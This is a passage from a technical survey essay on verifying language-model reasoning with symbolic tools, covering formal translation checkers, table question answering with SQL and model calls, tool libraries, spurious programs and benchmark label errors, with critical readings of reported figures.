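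Zhong and colleagues also tried to measure how translation quality affects checking. A language model rated translations of 400 robot plans from 1 to 10. The average was 7.72 when the checker reached the right verdict and 7.55 when it didn't. The researchers read this as evidence that better translations lead to better checking, but the gap is small compared with the spread within each group, and the ratings are a model's judgment.

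Perrier reports that the relaxed setting raised accuracy on the 199 questions from 19.6%, when GPT-5 gave only an answer, to 69.8%. The baseline is hard to believe, because the much weaker GPT-4o mini scored at least 92% on GSM8K when reasoning in prose in *TRUE* (Yang, 2026). Perrier mentions that GPT-5's output was often cut off, which may explain the low score. Accuracy in the relaxed setting was no higher than 69.8% largely because the system declines to answer when no solution passes, which happened on 59 questions.

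### Translating twice

One way to detect a bad translation is to compare it with a second one. *SymDiag* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a model write two versions of the reasoning in Prolog, a programming language that derives conclusions from facts and rules. The model translates the prose directly for the first version, and for the second it restates each step more strictly before translating it, to bring out hidden assumptions.

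A solver then applies two tests to each step. The first is whether the premises and constraints so far can all be true together. The second is whether the step's claim follows from what came before:

`earlier premises + earlier constraints + "the claim is false" → impossible`

If a step's premises can be true while its conclusion is false, the solver can return a counterexample. For instance, the claim that the team drops Roth does not follow from an average of 101.6 alone, because the sponsor's threshold could be 100. The counterexample shows that the step is missing a premise, which is more useful than a low score to someone repairing the argument.

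When a step fails, a component called the Self-Auditor checks whether the translation is at fault. It looks for large differences between the two programs and makes small changes, such as renaming a variable, to see if the failure disappears. Over repeated rounds of its feedback, the share of translations that passed its checks rose from 53.4% to 81.4%. Translation errors fell from 20.1% to almost zero, and the share of programs that failed to run fell from 5.5% to below 1%.

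Cui and colleagues treat only syntax-level faults as translation errors in this experiment. A program that labels $60 as a count has valid syntax, so they would not treat it as an error. The two translations also come from the same model and can share a misreading, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

The system accepts an argument if every step passes in at least one approved translation. Suppose there are two translations, each with an independent 10% chance of failing a sound step and a 10% chance of passing an unsound one. Adding the second translation would lower the chance of rejecting a sound step from 10% to 1%, but raise the chance of accepting an unsound one from 10% to 19%.

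Cui and colleagues tested the system on 240 human-checked arguments covering mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge. It scored an F1 of 70.7 for telling sound arguments from flawed ones, higher than a language-model judge and a reward model. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one number, and the researchers do not report the two separately, so a user cannot tell how often the system rejects sound arguments. When they removed one component at a time, F1 fell most without the solver's step-by-step checks.

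### Rerunning the steps without the results

Yang's method tests whether the written steps are complete enough for an executor that has not seen the question to recover the answer. The steps name operations and variables but leave out the intermediate results and the final answer. During execution, GPT-4o mini interprets the steps, and conventional code handles work such as arithmetic.

In the sponsor example, the steps would be to add the five season totals, divide by five and compare the result with 102. These steps would not include the mistaken 508, so the executor would get 103.6, which contradicts the original answer. The method can expose an arithmetic error or a missing step, but if the plan itself is wrong, for example because it includes Roth's 1984 season, executing it gives the same wrong answer as the original reasoning.

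Yang measured how many of GPT-4o mini's correct answers the executor could recover, averaging the results over four prompting styles and using 200 questions from each test.

| Test | Correct answers recovered |
|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 98.1% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 95.4% |
| CRUXEval (predicting what code does) | 94.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 85.8% |
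| BBH (varied reasoning puzzles) | 68.2% |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 38.5% |

Yang calls the unrecovered answers hidden failures, but many may not reflect faulty reasoning. HotpotQA questions depend on outside facts, which a list of operations does not supply. Recovery also varied with the prompt. On BBH, the executor recovered 95.8% of correct answers from ordinary chain-of-thought, but only 45.7% when the prompt asked the model to plan first and then solve. The model's accuracy was almost the same with both prompts (71.5% and 70.0%), so the difference in recovery may come from how it wrote its steps. Yang also acknowledges that the executor is only as reliable as the language model inside it.

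### Checking each claim as it is made

*SymStep* (Usmanova, Gao and colleagues, 2026) has the model state its reasoning in a checkable form from the start, so there is no prose to translate afterwards. The paper applies this mainly to logic puzzles, such as working out each person's job and drink from a list of clues. The model makes one claim per turn, such as "Adam, drink, Tea". A program keeps a grid of the values still possible for each person, rejects any claim that conflicts with the grid, and fills in a cell when only one value is left.

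The grid starts with every value marked as possible and does not contain the clues. In one of the paper's puzzles, Adam drinks tea, the doctor drinks coffee and Chris is not the doctor, so Beth must be the doctor. If the model first claims that Beth is the teacher, the program accepts this because no earlier claim conflicts with it. If the model later claims, correctly, that Beth is the doctor, the program rejects that claim. Usmanova and colleagues acknowledge that the program guarantees that accepted claims are consistent with each other, but not that they follow from the clues.

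After each claim it accepts, the program can also give a hint that names the unsolved cell with the fewest options left. An experiment tested the checking separately from these hints, using six puzzles, each run three times with Claude Haiku.

| Help given to the model | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| None (chain-of-thought) | 0% |
| Checking only | 72% |
| Hints only | 100% |
| Both | 100% |

With checking alone, the model failed by continuing without making progress. On these puzzles, hints about where to look next helped the model more than catching its errors did. The hints came from the symbolic grid, so this result supports symbolic help, though not checking in particular.

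On 35 small puzzles from a public benchmark, SymStep solved 97% with hints and 80% without, while direct prompting and chain-of-thought both scored zero. Zero is suspiciously low for puzzles with only two or three houses. Usmanova and colleagues admit that their software misread the longer answers of another model, Claude Sonnet, which also scored zero under ordinary prompting. A similar fault could have affected Haiku's scores. It would not have affected SymStep's, because SymStep takes its answers directly from the grid.

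### Before or after the answer

Translating free-form reasoning into formal steps afterwards reconstructs the reasoning behind an answer that already exists. A mistake in the translation therefore changes the result of the check but not the answer. When the formal steps are written first, they produce the answer, so a mistake in them carries through to it. A reader of a translation made afterwards may find a valid calculation that the model never did, or an error that the translation introduced.

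Neither approach reliably catches a misread question, but translating afterwards can handle partly formal arguments. A step that does not fit any rule goes to a model for judgment, whereas a system limited to fixed modules could not represent it. This flexibility requires extra model calls. In VeryTrace, the number of checks grows with the number of steps, and each repair means translating and checking again.

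For pure calculation, it would be simpler to continue from the 518 that the code returns once the translator has written `total = sum(points)`. VeryTrace instead reports the mismatch and prompts the model to revise its prose. Using the computed value would turn the method into program-of-thought, with the prose serving as a plan.

### Machine-checked proof

Formal proof in a system such as Lean is the strongest version of this approach, because a small, trusted program, rather than a model, checks every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that a model's hallucinations then do no harm, since the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. This now works at a scale that no human reviewer could match. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days to prove the theorem. In *LLMs are making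 formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic and its partner Theorem report machine-checked proofs of security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Smith (2026) gives the total length of these proofs in the title *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*. Although nobody has to read the proofs, a person still has to read the statements they prove. Fermat's theorem fits on one line (no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2), but the right statement for software is harder to settle. One of the proved properties is that test programs built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A compression library could meet that condition and still return the wrong file, so a person has to decide whether the condition covers what they need.

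## Questions the modules cannot express

The coverage of a set of modules is the share of questions they can express. A system has to decline the rest or hand them to a fallback, usually free-form prompting.

### Measuring coverage

The most direct way to measure a query language's coverage is to have people try to write a program for every question in a test set. In *On the Potential of Lexico-logical Alignments for Semantic Parsing to SQL Queries*, Shi, Zhao and colleagues (2020) had two annotators do this for 14,149 items from WikiTableQuestions. The annotators wrote SQL for 11,468 of them (81.1%), producing the SQUALL dataset. In an earlier analysis of 200 questions, LambdaDCS, another query language, covered 79%.

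The other 18.9% included questions with no single right answer ("show me an example of..."), questions about a date stored within a text column, and questions that the annotators considered beyond SQL, such as which team had the most consecutive wins. Whether a question is beyond SQL depends on the version and on how long a query the annotator is willing to write, because newer versions can count consecutive wins with a long query.

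Coverage also depends on how clean the tables are. SQUALL's annotators tidied some of the tables by hand, for example by extracting numbers from text. In *Binding Language Models in Symbolic Languages*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022) reran the SQUALL queries for 2,831 questions on tables without that tidying. The share of questions SQL could answer fell from 77.9% to 55.8%. The lower figure probably understates SQL's coverage, since queries written for the untidy tables could have included the extraction.

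A second measure is the share of programs that execute. *GLEAN* (Wang, 2026) ran SQUALL's 11,276 published queries; 95.2% executed, but only 72.0% returned the recorded answer. Most of the mismatches were differences in format, and a looser comparison accepted 89.8% of the results from queries that ran. Programs written by a model can do much worse. When Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, wrote Python for 200 questions from TableBench, a harder test set, 73.5% of the programs ran and 26.0% gave the right answer.

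The third measure is the fallback rate, the share of questions for which the system has to ask the model directly. For Plan-of-SQLs on WikiTableQuestions, it was 13.58%. If only a crash triggers the fallback, this rate misses every question that the language cannot express but for which the model still writes a query that runs. Cheng and colleagues found that Codex, a 2022 version of GPT-3 trained on code, used plain SQL to correctly answer 31.2% of the questions that have no SQUALL query. They examined 100 of these correct answers and judged a third of the SQL programs spurious.

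A model may also write one language better than another. In *Data Analysis in the Wild* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 54.5% of 145 questions correctly in Python and 24.1% in SQL. The SQL queries had more syntax errors and wrong columns. Much of the gap may therefore reflect the model's skill in writing SQL rather than the limits of what SQL can express. The comparison left out questions that ask for a chart, which SQL cannot draw.

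### What falls outside

The Roth table has only twelve rows, but it is easy to think of questions about it that MURMUR's modules cannot answer:

| Question | What is missing | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How many different teams did Roth ride for? | A module that ignores duplicates | 5 |
| What share of his points came with hb - honda? | Division | 88.4% (518 of 586) |
| Did his points rise every season from 1986 to 1989? | A comparison of successive rows | Yes (10, 108, 158, 190) |
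| How many of his twelve entries were on Japanese motorcycles? | The makers' countries | At least 11 |
| Was 1988 a successful season? | A rule for success | Depends on the rule |
| Which teams did he ride for in 1982, if one merged cell gives the year for both rows? | A year in the second row | yamaha and suzuki |

Missing operations are the easiest gap to fill. A `count_distinct` module would need only a few lines of code, and anyone could rerun it. It would add five options, one for each column, to the 505 in the first cycle of MURMUR's search. Division is harder to add because MURMUR's search cannot combine two separately computed numbers.

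Adding new operations can't supply facts that the table lacks. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a basketball question about rebounds after which the ball did not change possession. The table labels the relevant column "OREB", and the system has to know that this means offensive rebounds. In the Roth table, yamaha, suzuki and honda are Japanese makers, but the table doesn't show whether romer-juchem was a maker or a team that ran someone else's motorcycles, so the number of entries on Japanese motorcycles could be 11 or 12.

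A judgment becomes computable once a person chooses a rule. Roth scored 158 points in 1988 but won no races, so the season was a success if the rule requires more than 100 points and a failure if the rule requires at least one win. Either rule is a simple filter, but the modules have no basis for choosing between them.

Messy input can prevent the modules from answering even a simple question. If a merged "1982" cell becomes a year in the yamaha row and a blank in the suzuki row, `filter_eq` returns only yamaha. Jiang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate Table Question Answering with Accessible LLMs*, describe a table of ships whose speeds appear only inside text such as "320 bhp diesel, 10 knots (19 km/h)". To find the fastest ship in Auckland, a model first has to look at some cells to work out how to extract the speed, so a program written before seeing the data is likely to fail.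 In their example, the model filters the ships with SQL, extracts the speeds with a text pattern in Python and then sorts them. All three steps are code, so a reader can still rerun them.

Questions that need both SQL and a model's knowledge or reading of text are a minority in the standard test sets. In *Weaver*, Khoja, Gupta and colleagues (2025) found 510 such questions among 4,344 WikiTableQuestions items (11.7%) and 303 such items among 2,000 TabFact statements (15.2%). They reviewed only the items for which an earlier system had called a model, so the true shares could be higher.

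### Calling a model inside a program

That earlier system was Binder, which Cheng and colleagues built to extend SQL's coverage by letting a query call a language model. The question about Japanese motorcycles could become:

`SELECT COUNT(*) FROM t WHERE f("Is this a Japanese maker?"; team) = 'yes'`

A language model writes this query. When the query runs, `f` sends the team column to a model, which returns a new column of answers, and SQL counts the rows marked "yes".

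A reader can rerun the count and look over the model's answers for the five team names. But as with any neural module, rerunning the model call can't confirm that the answers are right. Cheng and colleagues noticed that Codex sometimes gave different outputs for the same prompt even with its randomness setting at zero, so a checkable record has to store the column of answers. A Binder program can also use the model to pick a single value, such as the shirt in a table that is best for a formal event. This leaves less to check, because the reader sees only the model's choice.

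Here is how often each method was right on the 2,831 questions, with Codex as the model throughout:

| Method | Questions with a SQUALL query | Questions without one | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form answer | 53.4% | 40.3% | 50.5% |
| SQL | 68.4% | 31.2% | 60.2% |
| Binder | 71.8% | 41.3% | 65.0% |

On the questions that annotators could not write in SQL, Binder beat SQL by ten points but beat free-form prompting by only one. Its main advantage over free-form prompting on these questions is that the reader gets a program and a column of intermediate answers. Binder also beat SQL on the questions that had a SQUALL query, and Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the untidy tables.

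The main difficulty is deciding when to call the model. In a sample of 100 Binder errors, 32 involved a missing or badly worded call. In 15 others, the program was right but its execution gave a wrong result, for example because the model misread a cell.

In Khoja and colleagues' tests on the 510 mixed questions, only 61% of Binder's queries ran, and 66% of those from BlendSQL, a similar system. With GPT-4o mini, Binder scored 24% and BlendSQL 26%, counting only the queries that ran. If the same execution rates apply to that model, Binder correctly answered about 15% of all the questions and BlendSQL about 17%. GPT-4o mini on its own scored 60.4%.

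BlendSQL's queries often failed because the model returned the wrong type of value for the surrounding SQL. *Play by the Type Rules* (2025) addresses this by inferring constraints on what each model call may return. Such a constraint could force a "yes" or "no" for every team, but it would allow either answer for romer-juchem.

*SEMA-SQL* (2026) automates writing, optimizing and executing such mixed queries. It contrasts this with Aryn, an earlier system that relies on a person to inspect and edit the plan. Automation saves work, but it also removes the step where someone could notice a badly worded call.

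### Letting a model write the answer

Khoja and colleagues' system, Weaver, adds another model call at the end. One of their questions is which country had the most competitors in a Grand Prix, but the table lists the drivers without their countries. Weaver uses SQL to list the drivers, a model to add a column of countries, and SQL again to count the drivers from each country. It saves the table after each step, then gives the last table and the question to a model, which writes the answer.

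On the 510 mixed questions, Weaver did better than the same model working alone in three of four cases:

| Model | Alone | With Weaver |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 60.4% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4o | 66.4% | 70.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67.5% | 69.6% |
| DeepSeek R1, distilled to 70B | 76.4% | 73.0% |

The exception was the only model tested that had learned to reason at length, and it also scored highest. All four models are old, so these results are weak evidence of how much Weaver would help a current one.

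The model that writes the answer may ignore or misread the last table, as it may with longer answers from Plan-of-SQLs. Checking for this takes much longer when the table has hundreds of cells than when it has one. Another gap is that Weaver continues from the last table that worked if a step crashes. If the filter for hb - honda crashed in a question about Roth's average, the next step could average all twelve rows and return 48.8.

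A model has to write the answer to some questions because no program could. Zhou and colleagues note that real users often want several sentences of analysis rather than a single value. For a verdict on Roth's 1988 season, modules could still supply the evidence that he scored 158 points, his second-highest total, and had no wins. The reader could check those figures but would have to judge the verdict themselves.

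### Larger libraries and tools that models write

A system can have a model write new functions and keep them for later use, instead of calling a model for each question. In *TroVE* (Wang, Neubig and Fried, 2024), a model answers a stream of questions in Python. For each question it tries three approaches: using functions already in its toolbox, writing a new one, and doing neither. The system runs all the programs and keeps one that gives the most common answer. If that program includes a new function, the system adds that function to the toolbox.

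Python could already express everything these functions do, so the functions make programs shorter without widening the range of questions they can express. Wang and colleagues tested the effect on WikiTableQuestions with CodeLlama 7B, a small model. Six people then judged whether solutions to 100 of the questions were correct.

| Functions available | Model's accuracy | Function calls per solution | New functions | People judging correctly | Seconds per solution |
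|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Python only | 20% | 24.3 | – | 77% | 25.5 |
| New ones for each question | 17% | 8.4 | 537 | 88% | 30.7 |
| TroVE's shared toolbox | 21% | 9.2 | 11 | 87% | 17.5 |

The toolbox barely changed the model's accuracy but made its solutions faster to check. The judging scores overstate how well participants judged the solutions, because about four in five solutions were wrong. If the 100 questions were typical, rejecting every solution would have scored about 80% with standard Python and 79% with TroVE. Participants did no better than that with standard Python and about eight points better with TroVE.

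A misleading function name in a shared toolbox can cause the same mistake many times. For example, one function printed in the paper, `calculate_remainder`, multiplies a list of numbers together before taking the remainder, which is not clear from its name. The system also keeps functions that are rarely used. It periodically removes those used fewer than ½ log₁₀(n) times after n questions, but this threshold is only 1.8 after all 4,344 questions in the WikiTableQuestions test, so a function used twice survives.

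TroVE's reported accuracy gains on mathematics problems mostly disappeared when Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025), in *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH*, gave standard Python the same 15 attempts per problem. Python's accuracy rose from the published 12% to 24%. TroVE reached 25% after they corrected a fault in how it chose among answers, but the one-point difference was not significant. They also cite an earlier finding that most of TroVE's tools were trivial or never reused. They did not retest whether the toolbox helps people check solutions, which is the more relevant benefit here.

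As a library grows, it becomes harder to find the right tool. *ToolLibGen* (2025) notes that a function for quadratic equations and another for trigonometric ones could both be named `get_root`. Its system groups related tools, and one agent merges each group into more general code. A second agent has a model answer the original questions with the merged tools, and requests changes if any fail. Accuracy rose by an average of 5% to 10% on the questions the tools came from, but by only a little over 3% on new ones. The review tests each tool on the questions that produced it, so a fault that affects only other inputs could remain. The prompt for using the library includes a warning not to trust the tools too much.

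*LIBRA* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests which existing tools can be connected. For each tool, a language model proposes a contract covering how to call it, which outputs other tools can use, what it changes and what counts as success. The system tries combinations in an isolated environment and records only the connections that work. These records help it find tools needed for a task's preparatory steps, which a search based on the wording of the request tends to miss. A successful trial is evidence that two tools connect, but only for the inputs tried.

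*Evolving from Lessons* (Su, Pi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with only five operators, which split cells, select rows, select columns, group values and sort them. After each question, the system adds to its advice on using them by turning the attempt into a written "skill" that the model can consult later, including lessons from failures. Accuracy was 5.91% higher on average than that of competing methods, with about 20% fewer tokens. The short list is easy for a reader to learn, but none of the operators adds or averages, so a model does that arithmetic when it writes the answer.

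### When narrow coverage is worth having

Suppose modules cover a share c of questions and answer them with accuracy a, and a fallback answers the rest with accuracy b. Then

`overall accuracy = ca + (1 − c)b`

but only the share c of answers come with a derivation.

In the Binder experiment, SQUALL had queries for 77.9% of the questions. SQL was right on 68.4% of those, and free-form prompting was right on 40.3% of the others. Using SQL where it applies and free-form prompting elsewhere would give an accuracy of 0.779 × 68.4 + 0.221 × 40.3 = 62.2%, compared with 50.5% for free-form prompting on every question.

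The modules improve accuracy over free-form prompting alone by c(a − a₀), where c is the share of questions they cover, a is their accuracy on those questions, and a₀ is the accuracy of free-form prompting on the same questions. The uncovered questions don't affect this gain because the fallback answers them either way. With Codex, the gain was 0.779 × (68.4 − 53.4), or 11.7 points. Comparing a with b, the fallback's accuracy on the uncovered questions, doesn't show whether the modules help, because the covered questions may be easier.

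With a much stronger model, a₀ may equal or exceed a, in which case the modules would add no accuracy, but they can still save checking time. Suppose the modules cover 30 of 100 questions about a long table and both methods are equally accurate on those 30. If checking a derivation takes 30 seconds and checking a free-form answer takes five minutes, checking all 100 answers takes 365 minutes with the modules instead of 500 without them.

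A narrow set is most useful when the same few operations come up repeatedly. A racing team that wants each rider's average and total points every month could answer all its questions with `filter_eq`, `avg` and `sum`, even though these three modules would cover only a small share of WikiTableQuestions. A narrow set also suits cases where a wrong answer is worse than none. If a is 97%, b is 90% and c is 30%, the full system is right 92.1% of the time. Without the fallback, it is right on 97% of the questions it answers but leaves 70 of every 100 unanswered.

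These calculations assume that the system can identify which questions its modules cover. Codex could not do this reliably, since it wrote SQL for questions that the annotators considered inexpressible. Using SQL for every question gave 60.2% accuracy instead of 62.2%. The 22% of questions without a SQUALL query could also get programs that looked as checkable as the rest.

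## Derivations that run correctly and still mislead

Even when the modules can easily express a question, a derivation that runs may not answer it.

### One word and one repeated year

The exact and partial matches for "honda" on the Roth table have the same type signature, so a type check can't tell them apart. The table compares them with a filter for the full name "hb - honda".

| Result | Team equals "honda" | Team contains "honda" | Team equals "hb - honda" |
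|---|---|---|---|
| Rows kept | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Total points | 14 | 532 | 518 |
| Average points | 14 | 88.7 | 103.6 |
| Most points in a season | 14 | 190 | 190 |
| Wins | 0 | 3 | 3 |

All fifteen results are computed correctly. The strictest filter gives the most misleading answer, that Roth never won with Honda. The two filters on the right agree on his wins and his best season, so anyone who tested only those questions would conclude that the two filters do the same thing.

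Counting rows can also mislead. `count` correctly returns 12 rows, but 1982 appears twice, so the sentence "Roth raced in 12 seasons" is false. The repeated year also lowers the average, since Roth's 586 points come to 48.8 per row but 53.3 per season.

Testing might not reveal this mistake. The two 1982 rows are for different teams and different classes, so the number of rows equals the number of seasons for each of the five teams and each of the three classes. A tester could find all eight counts correct and still get the wrong answer for Roth's whole career.

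### Data that hides the difference

Researchers who grade text-to-SQL systems, which translate questions into database queries, have the same problem. They usually run the system's query and a human-written reference query on one test database, and accept the system's query if the results match. *The Stochastic Shift* (Alrashed, Özcan and colleagues, 2026) describes a query that passed without DISTINCT, the SQL keyword that removes duplicates, because the test data contained no duplicates. *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) warns that a query with a missing condition can pass if every record in the data meets that condition. On the Roth table, a query about his 250cc seasons with hb - honda could omit the class and still return the right answer, because all five hb - honda rows are 250cc.

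*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) instead searches for a database on which the two queries give different results. It limits each table to a set number of rows and writes the two queries, plus the condition that their results differ, as one logical formula. A solver then looks for data that satisfies the formula. If one query keeps ids above 1 and the other keeps ids above 2, a single row with the id 2 separates them. Two rows with the same year would separate a query that counts rows from one that counts distinct years. If the solver finds no such data, the queries give the same results on every database up to that size.

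They applied the method to ten text-to-SQL systems on BIRD, a widely used benchmark, and the systems' accuracy fell by 11.3 to 14.2 points. But the reference query was often the one at fault. One question asks for the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein, and the reference query includes this condition:

`rnp != '-' OR '+-'`

The person who wrote the query evidently meant to exclude both "-" and "+-". The database treats the text after OR as false, so the query excludes only "-". It ran without error and returned the same date of birth as the system's query, and nobody noticed the mistake. None of the ten systems wrote a query equivalent to the human-written one.

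Another question is how many male patients with Behçet's disease had an examination between 1995 and 1997 and did not stay in hospital. The reference query counts examination records and the system's query counts patients, but both return 2 on the test database. Klopfenstein and colleagues consider both readings reasonable, since the person asking might want to know the hospital's workload or the number of people. The two counts for Roth, 12 entries and 11 seasons, differ in the same way.

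The fall in accuracy therefore reflects wrong programs, wrong reference queries and ambiguous questions. The search also needs a reference query, which a person with a new question doesn't have. A language model can replace the search by inventing a small database and working through both queries on it, but this still requires a reference query. When Alrashed and colleagues tried this on queries that mix SQL with model calls, the method caught every flawed query but rejected about a third of the correct ones. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 14 flawed and 37 correct queries.

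### Right answers from wrong programs

*Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Execution-based Spurious Program Filtering* (Lee, Kim and Jung, 2023) gives an example of a spurious program for an Olympic medal table. The question is how many nations won more than ten silver medals. The answer is 5, but a program that looks up Japan's rank also returns 5.

Running the same program on other data can show how often this happens. Lee and colleagues used a dataset that pairs each statement, such as "There is a blue square", with four pictures. The statement may be true of some pictures and false of others. Their best parser was right on 89.4% of pictures but got all four right for only 75.2% of statements, so about 16% of its correct answers came from programs that failed on another picture for the same statement. The true share of spurious programs could be higher, because a wrong program can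 also be right on all four pictures by luck.

Lee and colleagues use a majority vote to keep spurious programs out of the training data. They take the programs that gave the right answer, run them on data from other training examples, and drop those whose results differ most from the rest. For tables, they first replace the column names and values in each program with ones of the same type from the new table. In a sample of 30 statements checked by hand, 99.5% of the dropped programs were spurious, but the filter removed only 40% of the spurious programs. A stricter threshold removed 82%, but the parser trained with it did worse.

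Filtering added 1.2 points to the share of statements judged correctly for all four pictures, and raised accuracy on WikiTableQuestions from 44.4% to 44.8%. But the vote can remove the correct program. For "There are 2 black blocks", most programs behaved like "at least 2", so the filter dropped the ones that tested for exactly 2. Gupta, Singh and Gardner (2021), in *Enforcing Consistency in Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing*, had earlier favoured programs that translate the same phrase the same way across related statements. Combined with a more uniform set of functions, this preference improved on the best previous result for the picture dataset by 10 points.

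For *ViUniT* (Panagopoulou, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), two experienced Python programmers examined 100 programs that had correctly answered questions about photographs. About a third of the programs had some fault, 23% needed significant rewriting, and the graders judged that 14% did not answer the question at all. These shares are approximate because the graders often disagreed about the exact grade. The paper also seems to contradict itself on how many programs were faulty. The abstract says that 33% were incorrect, the introduction says that only 33% were correct, and the results section says that 77% were fully correct. Only the abstract's figure fits the introduction's statement that the 23% needing significant rewriting were 70% of the incorrect programs.

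The supplement to the published version, *ViUniT* (2025), includes the question "Are there any plastic tables in the picture?" One program answers yes if it finds anything plastic or any table. It would answer correctly for every photograph of a plastic table, but it would also say yes to a wooden table with a plastic cup on it. *PropTest* (2024) generates tests of properties that an answer should have, such as its type, but this program passes a type test because "yes" is a valid answer to a yes-or-no question.

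Panagopoulou and colleagues test the programs' logic on generated pictures. A language model writes descriptions of several pictures, with the expected answer for each, and an image generator draws them. The system runs five candidate programs on five of these pictures and keeps the program that gets the most answers right. This reduced the share of programs with serious faults from 23% to 14%, even though a quarter of the test pictures didn't match their expected answers.

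### The same problem with new numbers

If a model writes a sound program for a word problem, it should be able to write the same program when only the numbers change. *Program-of-Thought Reveals LLM Abstraction Ceilings* (Zhou, Bardoliya and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 6,701 variants of 1,121 GSM8K problems and 1,513 variants of 268 MATH problems, each needing the same procedure as its original. Each cell in the table below gives a model's percentage accuracy on the original problems and then on the variants.

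| Model | GSM8K, prose | GSM8K, program | MATH, prose | MATH, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.9 → 72.5 | 88.9 → 75.7 | 84.8 → 52.5 | 81.9 → 59.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.9 → 44.6 | 57.6 → 49.2 | 32.9 → 20.5 | 31.3 → 24.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.0 → 81.1 | 97.0 → 83.5 | 99.9 → 71.5 | 94.4 → 70.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.7 → 69.0 | 70.0 → 55.9 | 89.8 → 45.2 | 47.5 → 36.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 97.3 → 72.6 | 94.6 → 80.1 | 99.9 → 71.8 | 93.7 → 64.3 |
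| DeepSeek V3.2-Exp | 97.0 → 73.8 | 96.8 → 77.0 | 99.6 → 67.6 | 96.3 → 66.5 |

Accuracy fell less with programs than with prose in 11 of the 12 comparisons. But programs were also less accurate than prose on the original problems in all 12, which explains part of the smaller fall. Accuracy on the variants is more relevant to someone with a new question, and there programs beat prose for five of the six models on GSM8K but for only two on MATH.

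The size of a fall in accuracy can be misleading. From the original GSM8K problems to the variants, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell by 24.7 points with prose and by only 14.1 with programs, which makes the programs look more robust. But writing programs reduced its accuracy from 93.67% to 69.99% on the originals and from 69.0% to 55.9% on the variants. Zhou and colleagues do not explain these reductions. They limited the output of reasoning models to 2,048 tokens, so Qwen3-8B may sometimes have run out of space before finishing its program, although the same limit applied to its prose.

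The recorded answers are also wrong for about 8% of the GSM8K variants and 17% of the MATH variants. Zhou and colleagues report that removing these variants changes the results only modestly, which is surprising. If a model never matches a wrong recorded answer, it can score at most 83% on the MATH variants. On that assumption, Llama 4 Maverick's 71.5% would be 86.1% of the correctly labelled variants, and its fall on MATH would shrink from 28.4 points to 13.8. Bad labels may therefore explain much more of the fall than the paper suggests.

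Missing rounding steps cause another group of errors. Suppose Roth keeps averaging 103.6 points a season, and someone asks how many full seasons he needs to reach 1,036 points. Dividing gives exactly 10. If the target changes to 1,000, the same program returns 9.65, but the answer is still 10 because the question asks for full seasons. The program never had a rounding step, but this didn't affect its answer to the original question. When Zhou and colleagues rounded the answers automatically, accuracy on the GSM8K variants rose by 6 to 8 points in the two small models they studied most closely.

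They then fine-tuned these models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on GSM8K solutions written in Python. In one version of the training data, typed variables such as `alice_books: int` replaced the names and numbers. With rounding applied, the number of problems that Llama got right in the original but wrong in at least one variant fell from 431 to about 212. But the number of problems that the models got wrong in the original and in every variant rose from 20 to 48 for Llama and from 158 to about 204 for Mistral, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models "learn to fail the same way".

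That conclusion is true of those problems but too bleak overall. Without rounding, Llama's accuracy rose by about five points on both the originals and the variants of GSM8K, so the gap between them barely changed. On MATH, its accuracy fell slightly. Removing the rounding made little difference when the model answered in prose.

### Writing code once or step by step

Writing code one step at a time should give a model more chances to notice an error. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026) compared this approach with prose and with a single program. It tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 pairs from GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in GSM8K problems.

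| Method | Original | Changed | Fall | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 97.9% | 96.6% | 1.3 points | 18 | 5 |
| One program | 97.2% | 95.5% | 1.7 points | 31 | 14 |
| Code step by step | 96.4% | 95.0% | 1.4 points | 25 | 11 |

Prose did best on every measure except the number of wrong answers that became right, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.096). Some problems also appear several times in the sample, including one about how long Mike spends writing to his pen pals, for which the correct answer is 3 hours. The step-by-step method doubled the time on all eight appearances of the original, apparently because it counted the letters he receives as well as those he writes. This error accounts for more than half of the 15-problem gap between prose and step-by-step code on the originals. No step returned an error message,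 so the extra turns gave the model no feedback about the mistake.

In another problem, Pat wants to fill a 111-foot-long flower bed with flowers that are 1 foot wide and 1.5 feet apart. Pat already has 17 flowers and can buy more for $6 each. All three methods gave about $162, but the recorded answer is $342. Kutakh treats this as a failure of the model to understand the problem, but the recorded answer is doubtful too. It matches 111 / 1.5 = 74 flowers, which ignores their width. The models' answer matches 111 / 2.5, rounded down to 44 flowers, which includes an unnecessary gap after the last flower. A row of 45 flowers with 44 gaps between them fills exactly 111 feet, so Pat needs 28 more flowers and should pay $168. Because the three methods agree, comparing them would seem to confirm the incorrect $162.

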